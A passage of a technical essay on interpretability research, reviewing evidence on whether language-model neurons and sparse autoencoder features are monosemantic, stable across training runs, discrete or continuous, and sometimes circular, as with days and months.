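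- Simulation: replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- Writing new text: a model that read the description could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 92.2% result does not favour either account, because superposition also leaves neurons inactive most of the time. It works best with rare features, and in the toy example with p = 0.1, the shared number is zero for 81% of inputs. The descriptions are better evidence against arbitrary mixing, since a short description could hardly predict when a neuron that represents many unrelated concepts will activate. But the test, telling a matching passage from a random one, is fairly easy, and a description that covered only the neuron's main concept might pass it.

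Sparsity also depends on which neurons the researchers count. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that Tigges and colleagues left alone a shared expert that is active on every token. With this expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

In a follow-up test of 23 models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needed per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This rise fits the idea that larger networks divide concepts more finely. It also means that an explanation of a single prediction has to cover far more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

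The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not test the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

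Examining a neuron's output tests for mixing more directly. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what these vectors contribute to a model's predictions. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, although the inputs look unrelated. An automated description of what activated the neuron did not mention the name.

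The information bottleneck would favour such a neuron, since both inputs support the same prediction. It is less clear whether the neuron represents one concept. The neuron cleanly detects contexts where "John" comes next, but the program and the evangelist have little in common apart from the name.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some neurons therefore match a category and also meet the criterion of having a predicted effect.

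In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a specific task needs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured whether it preferred a singular or plural verb. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. Of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, about 100 were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

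When Arora and colleagues analyzed the layers' outputs instead, where the neurons' contributions have already mixed, they needed about 100 times as many units. They suggest that neurons work better because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons.

In a second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. This is good evidence that neurons can be useful units for explaining a task, but it does not rule out superposition. A neuron that helps choose plural verbs could also serve an unrelated function in texts about chemistry, and these tests would not detect it.

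### What counts as one job?

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against reading much into the 90% figure, which depends partly on how many weak activations the researchers include. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Among strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% are not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were fairly small.

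The figure also depends on how researchers count a neuron's jobs, such as whether they treat similar idioms in two languages as one job or two. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The pairing could be arbitrary, or it could reflect how common tornadoes are on Colorado's eastern plains. Unless researchers decide in advance what counts as related, they could cite this neuron as evidence for either mixing or merging.

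The choice of texts also matters. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreak attempts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Unusual texts are especially important for detecting superposition, because it works best for features that rarely occur together. If a neuron represents two features and one is missing from the sample, the neuron will seem to represent only the other.

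InceptionV1 also provides contrary evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps among those found in single neurons. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. If these features are real, combinations of neurons represent concepts that no single neuron represents.

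*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that several researchers doubt the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argued that the field can explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's, since knowing what most neurons respond to would not tell us how they work together.

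### Superposition between the neurons

Both accounts could be right about different parts of a network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward (MLP) layers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, and all of the roughly 459,000 neurons add their vectors to it. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so many of these vectors must overlap. Each neuron could therefore have a single function while its output still shares dimensions with others. The number of neurons doesn't prove that the stream holds hundreds of thousands of separate features, because many neurons may contribute similar information.

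Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting this interference would probably not be worthwhile. The slight preference for single directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured in the residual stream could be a sign of limited correction there. As further evidence, Linsefors cites a method that divides a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components than neurons. If the neurons held many more features than there are neurons, we might expect the opposite.

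### Predictions that separate the accounts

Mixing and merging can both produce a neuron that responds to several things, but they lead to different predictions:

| Test | If the network mixes unrelated concepts | If the network merges related concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a new random start | Different concepts share a neuron each time | Similar concepts merge each time |
| Reduce the number of neurons | More unrelated concepts share each neuron, until the network drops some | Fine distinctions disappear before broad ones |
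| Show two concepts that share a neuron together | Each distorts the network's record of the other | The neuron responds to their common property |
| Read several neurons together | The separate concepts can be recovered | The lost distinction cannot be recovered |

The retraining prediction assumes that many pairings of unrelated concepts are about equally good, as in the toy model with independent features. Real concepts co-occur to different degrees, so a network that mixes unrelated concepts might still mix some of the same pairs each time it is retrained. The test would be most useful with concepts that are equally rare and equally unlikely to appear together.

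Cammarata's experiments mainly test the effect of having fewer neurons, and their results favour merging. The last test in the table would also suit the layer with ten neurons. If a probe could recover a curve's angle from those ten neurons about as accurately as from the original 480, the layer would have kept the distinction in combinations of neurons. If the angle were gone, the shortage would have produced a broader category.

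## Do sparse autoencoders recover features that the network learned?

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features that are spread over combinations of neurons. The SAE rewrites the network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries match categories that people can describe. But training makes an SAE use only a few entries for any activations, so the categories could come from the network, from the text it processes or from the SAE itself.

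### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder. The encoder gives each dictionary entry a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations x plus a constant. The sparsity rule turns these scores into values z₁, z₂, …, zₘ, most of which are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and b is a constant vector. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe two common sparsity rules:

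- L1 penalty: negative scores become 0, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ), which is the squared error plus a charge for the total activity.
- Top-k: the k highest scores stay, the rest become 0, and training minimises the squared error alone.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons, that the direction for "blue" is (1, 0) and that the direction for "square" is (0, 1). A picture of a blue square then produces (1, 1). Separate entries for "blue" and "square" rebuild this vector exactly, with a total activity of 2. A single entry for "blue square", with the direction (0.71, 0.71), also rebuilds it exactly, with an activity of only 1.41. The L1 penalty favours the single entry, and a top-k rule with k = 1 has to use it. (Training keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could avoid the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values.)

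Both rules impose sparsity but not discreteness.

As with neurons, researchers label an entry by having a language model describe the passages that activate it most strongly, then test whether the description predicts which new passages will also activate it strongly. The label therefore depends on a set of examples rather than on the direction itself, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Räz's objection applies here too, because the same examples can fit several concepts.

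Early work in 2023 used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small language models and found entries for DNA sequences and legal terms, and by 2024 researchers had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list all of a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of entries that cannot be broken down further.

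### Different features from different random starts

The first doubt concerns uniqueness. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. An algorithm then paired the entries of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and directions at right angles have 0.)

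Two SAEs with about 32,000 entries each, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 entries shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched entries were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of features.

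In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 dictionary entries. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

The unstable entries had less effect on the model's predictions. Because they were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable entry, but removing the stable entries still damaged the predictions much more. Unstable entries also tended to concern spelling rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% of the descriptions of stable entries.

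An SAE can also find a real region of activation space but divide it up arbitrarily. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane, and the other 80 were not confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but entries for the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of entries can describe such a plane about equally well. In GPT-2, the unstable entries also occupied a region with relatively few dimensions, and that region stayed similar from one SAE to the next. This does not prove that every unstable entry results from dividing a region arbitrarily.

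The sparsity rule also affects stability, as this selection of their GPT-2 results shows. JumpReLU, a third rule, learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.

| Sparsity rule | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
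| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible entries but the least accurate reconstruction. Reproducible entries can be wrong, because training an SAE may produce the same error every time.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also changes its entries. In one early example, an entry for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split in a larger SAE into three entries for letters, digits and encoded text. Leask and colleagues studied such changes by adding entries from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some of these entries reduced the smaller SAE's error, so it must have been missing information. Others increased the error because the smaller SAE already represented the same thing.

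Leask and colleagues also trained another SAE on the directions of an SAE's entries. It broke down an entry for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity rule encourages an SAE to combine concepts into one entry like this. For example, six entries are enough to describe pictures that each show one of three shapes in one of three colors, but an SAE with nine entries can give each combination its own entry, so that each picture needs one active entry instead of two.

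Cammarata's larger image classifiers also had finer concepts, but those were different networks, whereas here only the SAE's dictionary grows. The level of detail therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, so an SAE with specific entries does not show that the network uses concepts that specific.

A less obvious problem is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe in *A is for Absorption*. They found that a general dictionary entry can fail to activate on some inputs where a more specific entry activates instead. In their toy model, a parent feature was active for 25% of inputs and a child feature for 5%. The SAE recovered both features when they were independent, but not when the child appeared only with the parent.

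The L1 penalty causes this. Both features have a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. With separate entries for parent and child, the average total activity is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. If the child's entry instead points in the combined direction, with an activity of 1.41, the parent's entry can stay off whenever the child is present, and the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favors the arrangement with the gap because its total activity is lower.

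Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One SAE entry seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive for "short", even though the model could spell the word. An entry for "short" was active instead. It pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but its activity was about five times as high, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" entry strongly affected the model's choice of first letter, but not after Chanin and colleagues had removed the "starts with S" component from it.

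The gap was therefore in the SAE's description, not in the network. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. An entry can look like a clean category in the examples that activate it and still miss many cases, so checking only those examples is not enough.

### Fragments of images

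SAEs for image models have a related problem. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each one. A standard SAE encodes every patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its loss. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) explains that this amounts to assuming that neighbouring patches are independent. But objects usually cover several patches. In DINOv2, an image model, a patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than random patches from the same image did.

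If nothing encourages an SAE to encode neighbouring image patches similarly, it may spread one object over several entries or leave holes in the area that an entry covers. Mencattini and colleagues designed an SAE that estimates part of each patch's code from neighbouring patches and uses separate entries for local details. On artificial data with known concepts, it recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in an average of 96% of comparisons. On DINOv2, with a top-k rule, it raised the F1 score of the best entry for a labelled category from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's score. Its reconstructions were less accurate, especially in fine detail.

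The image model stayed the same, so some of the fragmentation must come from the standard method. But the new method favours entries that cover whole regions, and the human labels in the test also mark whole regions, so the better match does not show that the network itself uses these features.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a network could have a fixed set of features even though SAEs disagree. Each SAE may simply have room for only some of them. Their theory starts from the linear equation of the first section, which they shorten to

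f(x) = Az(x)

where the columns of A are M feature directions and z(x) lists the features' values. Their postulate adds two conditions:

- Sparsity: the values are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero for any input.
- Readability: ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K nonzero values, where γ is a fixed positive number.

The readability condition ensures that the vector f(x) determines the features. Suppose two lists, z and z′, each have at most K nonzero values and produce the same vector. Their difference has at most 2K nonzero values, and A(z − z′) = 0. The condition then implies that ‖z − z′‖ = 0, so the lists are identical.

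The uniqueness theorem also assumes that every combination of K features occurs and that their strengths vary freely. Suppose that another readable dictionary, with m entries and at most k active at once, describes every f(x) exactly. Peng and colleagues proved that:

- k cannot be smaller than K.
- If m = M and k = K, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their entries.
- If m is smaller than M, k must be at least 2K.

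A dictionary can therefore use fewer entries overall only if it sometimes needs at least twice as many at once. The "blue square" example does not contradict this because it does not meet the assumptions. No shape in it is both red and blue, and the strengths never vary. If a picture could be faintly blue but strongly square, an entry with a fixed mixture of the two could not rebuild it exactly.

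Real SAEs are usually too small to hold every feature, and they only approximate the activations. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all features beyond the m most common. An SAE with m entries then recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers more and more features, starting with the most common.

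Peng and colleagues explain this by comparing a dictionary to a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk might invent one word for both, but separate words are better for describing a tree on its own. The theorem therefore requires that, for any two features, each sometimes appears without the other. It also requires the SAE to allow the right number of active entries and to come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error for its size.

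The guarantee is fairly weak. If the probability of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only as √m, where m is the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guaranteed number.

A third theorem covers hierarchies. If "dog" and "cat" appear only with their parent, "pet", a large enough SAE should have one entry that is active for all pets and one each for dogs and cats. This result is compatible with absorption because the two rest on different assumptions about strength. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, parent and child both have a strength of 1, so the parent's entry can fall to 1 − 1 = 0 while the child's entry supplies both directions. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent. If the parent's strength were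 1 and the child's were 2, the parent's entry would have to be 1 − 2 = −1, but SAE entries cannot be negative.

These features need not be binary. The uniqueness theorem and the recovery principle both assume that feature strengths vary continuously, so neither applies to features that take only the values 0 and 1. Like Eisenstat's theory of condensation, this theory gives a reason to expect separate units but not discrete values.

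### Three tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and a version of Llama from Nvidia. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on the embeddings of 90 million texts, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The first prediction is that features in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues found that 72.6% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries for Gemini, and 69.4% for the Llama model, had a match in all five larger sizes. When they instead compared which texts activated the entries, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

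SAEs trained on different datasets should also share the features common to both. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of datasets. At most 15% of principal components matched, and the share was usually close to zero.

The third prediction is that large SAEs recover parent and child features together. Peng and colleagues tested this with three hierarchies: the first letters of words, places and species. On average, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 entries recovered every level best. In some cases, a parent feature disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. The table shows how often the best Gemini entry for words beginning with "a" was active for words with each of four beginnings.

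| Entries in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues compare the entries of small SAEs to molecules, which larger SAEs separate into atoms. An SAE with only one entry represents pets in general. With two entries, it may have one for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no entry covers all pets. With three, it can have separate entries for "pet", "dog" and "cat".

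However, dictionary size may not be the main cause of the dip. The largest SAEs could use 128 entries at once, while those with up to 4,096 entries could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. This suggests that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active entries.

The theory also helps explain why dictionaries differ between random seeds. It guarantees recovery of only the most common features, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that entries that were stable across seeds were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose used dictionaries with at least 32,000 entries, which have room for many rare features.

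The theorems assume that sparse features exist but do not prove it. The tests support this assumption without ruling out other explanations. For example, SAEs could agree because they all pick up common topics in the texts, even if the network does not represent those topics as units. Principal components are a weak comparison because they must be at right angles to one another and can change a lot with the data. The results also cover only embedding models, not the layers inside a model that generates text.

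Some evidence suggests that each network has its own features. The largest SAEs for the two embedding models had about 11,000 features in common, such as "mechanical bearings" and "trade tariffs and protectionism". These were only about 8% of their features, although a looser criterion gives about 21%.

Training may also miss features that exist. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, with some features much more common than others, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the other designs 7–9%. All four designs still explained 71% of the variance, so an accurate reconstruction did not mean that the SAE had found the right features. Most of the features recovered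 were among the most common, as the theory predicts.

### SAEs on untrained networks

An untrained network offers a more direct way to separate what a network learned from what its inputs supply. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

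- the trained model;
- the model before any training;
- a model with random weights that had the same averages and variances as the trained ones;
- a similar random model that kept the trained vectors for individual tokens;
- a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

A language model described 100 entries sampled from each SAE. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and used each description to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the entry. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

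For the largest model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained version's, while the control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random and trained models' activations about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

The features were different, though. In the random models, most entries responded to one token or a few. In the trained model, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if training had produced more abstract features. Descriptions of the simple token detectors scored well because they were accurate, even though the random models had not learned those categories.

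Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the text already has sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same features are active. An SAE trained on a random network could therefore find a detector for a rare word simply because the word is rare and always enters the network as the same token.

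The other explanation is that random networks create or strengthen sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data made of sparse features, and separately Gaussian noise, through a small random network. Beforehand, an SAE could describe the sparse-feature data much more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network had made even noise look sparse. Real word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in full language models.

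### Comparisons with random baselines

Later studies found measures that do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability test on an untrained GPT-2. Most of the stable entries disappeared, leaving mainly unstable ones, but automated descriptions could still score highly. Reproducibility is therefore better evidence of learned structure than an accurate description.

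*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features directly in the dimensions of the activation vectors, without an SAE. None of 175 target features reached the required score of 0.75 in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, while 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. The average scores were about 0.60 to 0.68 in the untrained models and 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained ones. The paper also searched without target features, examining 200 candidates in each untrained model, and found only one feature, which responded to an incoherent mixture of words.

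Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They tested three restricted SAEs on a layer of the trained Gemma 2 2B. The first had random directions that stayed fixed during training. The second also started with random directions, but training could change them as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. The third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could change the entries' directions and thresholds but not the patterns they responded to.

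| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single entry at detecting a concept | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Score for editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for a JumpReLU SAE, and the others are for SAEs that use a variant of top-k. The SAE with near-random directions also scored 0.88 for the accuracy of its descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

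The SAE with directions near random may be similar to the trained SAE because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. That may be enough to capture much of what the network learned. The SAEs with fully random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

The concept test gives stronger grounds for doubt, because completely random directions did as well as trained ones. The SAE had 73,728 entries, so some were likely to match a given concept by chance. The editing test has a similar weakness. For example, it swaps a learned set of entries between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan. A successful edit shows that these entries together carry the relevant information, but not that the network uses any one of them as a unit.

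## Are features on or off, or do they vary continuously?

A sparse autoencoder's entries can be active at any strength, but most tests measure only when they are active. If the underlying features are either on or off, the exact strength should carry little information, and replacing it with 0 or 1 should do little harm. Researchers have tried this replacement both with dictionaries and with a network's own units.

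### Dictionaries with two values

Many dictionary entries match their descriptions only when they are strongly active. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe one such entry for the small language model SmolLM2-135M. The entry responds to Python documentation strings across the top 70% of its activation range, but at lower strengths it also responds to many texts that contain no code.

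To remove such differences, Quirke and colleagues added a step to the top-k rule that sets every selected positive score to 1. Each entry then either adds its direction at one fixed length or adds nothing. They tested this on SAEs and on transcoders, which have the same design but predict a layer's output from its input.

Binary transcoders for SmolLM2-135M had average scores at least as high as ordinary ones on the usual test of how well an entry's description predicts its activity. This held in every layer and at every level of sparsity. But they explained less of the variation in the activations, and inserting their output into the language model raised its loss more.

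The binary dictionaries also had more entries that fired very often and fitted no clear description. In one layer, the most frequent entry fired on over half of all tokens, while no entry in the ordinary dictionary fired on more than 10%. A plain average gives such entries little weight. If nine entries each fire on 1% of tokens and score 0.9, and a tenth fires on 50% and scores 0.5, the plain average is 0.86, but weighting each entry by how often it fires reduces it to 0.56. With this weighting, the ordinary transcoders for SmolLM2-135M did slightly better than the binary ones.

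Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from weak activations moved into the frequent entries. To see how this could happen, suppose a feature's strength can be any whole number from 0 to 7. An ordinary dictionary needs only one entry to represent it, but a binary dictionary could use three entries with fixed strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and switch on the ones that add up to the right amount. The entry with strength 4 is on whenever the feature's strength is 4 or more, which is easy to describe. The entry with strength 1 is on when the feature's strength is 1, 3, 5 or 7, so it fires often and matches no sensible category.

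They did not test this explanation directly, and the higher error could have other causes. Binary dictionaries are harder to train, and the usual training method left most entries in the binary SAEs unused. A larger dictionary might also have made up for some of the lost strengths. In a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary transcoder scored higher even after weighting (0.80 compared with 0.66), so the advantage that disappeared in the small model may persist in others.

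### Binarizing a network's own units

A dictionary is a second network, so its errors may be poor evidence about the first. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied a similar test to a network's own units. They trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. They chose 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it and froze every other unit at its average activation.

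Next, they gave each remaining unit a low level ℓ and a high level r, and replaced its activation x with

ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise.

If the two levels are 0.1 and 0.9, for example, an activation of 0.6 becomes 0.9. To find starting levels, Gao and colleagues tried cutting each unit's range a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, and took the average activation on each side of each cut. They introduced the steps gradually and then measured how much worse the model did on the task.

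The models could often still perform the task. Two values suit some units, such as a neuron that is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. They did not suit others. The values of some attention units grew steadily through a text so that recent tokens would receive more attention. Another unit had three meanings: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list.

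Even this last unit takes more than three values, because the model computes nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 40 give 0.05, the same as one in 20. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that it often closed such lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The on-off feature appears only later, where the network has to produce one of two answers. There, an attention head compares the average with a threshold and gives a positive signal only for nested lists.

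These experiments also varied network size. Larger models were generally easier to binarize when the number of nonzero weights was fixed, and models with fewer nonzero weights were harder to binarize when total size was fixed. We would expect the opposite if a shortage of weights made units switch on and off. With fewer resources, each unit may instead have to carry more information in how strongly it activates. However, the results were very noisy, and tasks with two answers favour units with two values.

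### Counting bits with a binary code

A smaller network is only one kind of compression. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, limited bits more directly. Their autoencoder also has entries that are 0 or 1, and its loss has three parts:

- the error in reconstructing the language model's activations;
- an entropy penalty, which estimates how many bits it takes to record which entries are on across a batch of inputs;
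- a covariance penalty, which discourages entries from switching on and off together, so that adding up their separate entropies gives a good estimate of the total.

The first test of the autoencoder used artificial vectors, each the sum of a random subset of r fixed directions. A fair coin toss decided whether to include each direction, so every vector contained r bits. The autoencoder's estimate of the number of bits closely matched r, but without the two penalties it was clearly too high. The method can therefore find an efficient binary code when the data have one.

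For Llama 3.2 1B, whose layers have 2,048 dimensions, the estimates stayed below 700 bits per vector. The reconstructions were imperfect, so these estimates leave out some of the information in the activations. In a related test, Cho and colleagues compressed sets of activations to about 1% of their original size, but the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.68 to 0.82 with the originals. The method produces a binary code for any data, so the estimate does not show that Llama uses binary features.

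The binary autoencoder avoided the very frequent entries that appeared in Quirke and colleagues' dictionaries, probably because the entropy penalty discourages them. In later layers, it also found many more interpretable entries than a top-k SAE. In layer 14, a language model could at least partly interpret 3,963 of the binary entries and 1,900 of the top-k SAE's, although the binary entries had a lower average score (0.32 compared with 0.39). In layer 5, the top-k SAE found more interpretable entries.

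Some of the extra entries may be pieces of continuous features. Cho and colleagues suggest that their method splits properties such as color into several binary entries. They also combined groups of bits into single graded values, in the same way as the entries worth 4, 2 and 1. In layer 11, going from one bit per value to four reduced the reconstruction error by 40% and the number of active entries from 5,464 to 2,841. This fits their explanation, but the combined code also allows more levels in the reconstruction, so the lower error alone does not prove that the features were continuous.

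### Circles of days and months

Some properties need more than one number, however finely each number varies. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several dimensions is more than a collection of simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the space splits it into parts that meet either of two conditions:

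- The parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude may be roughly like this, since knowing one says little about the other.
- The parts are never active together. A set of directions for breeds of dog is like this if each dog has only one breed.

A circle meets neither condition. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal position of 0.6, its vertical position must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two coordinates are not independent. Rotating the circle doesn't make them independent, because it leaves the circle unchanged. We also can't split the circle into parts that are active at different times, because both coordinates are nonzero at almost every point.

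Real activations are never perfectly independent or exclusive, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they came. They estimated the mutual information between the two coordinates at every rotation and kept the lowest value. They also searched for the narrow band containing the largest share of the points. A feature is more likely to be irreducible if the lowest mutual information is high and no narrow band contains many points.

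To find candidate features, one study grouped SAE entries that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models used these circles to calculate with days and months, which wrap around at the end of the week or year.

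A feature can be circular and still discrete, as it would be if the days of the week formed seven tight clusters around a circle. It is continuous if the network also uses the space between the clusters, as in Anthropic's example of midnight on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues report that the circle for days in Mistral 7B reflects a continuous notion of time.

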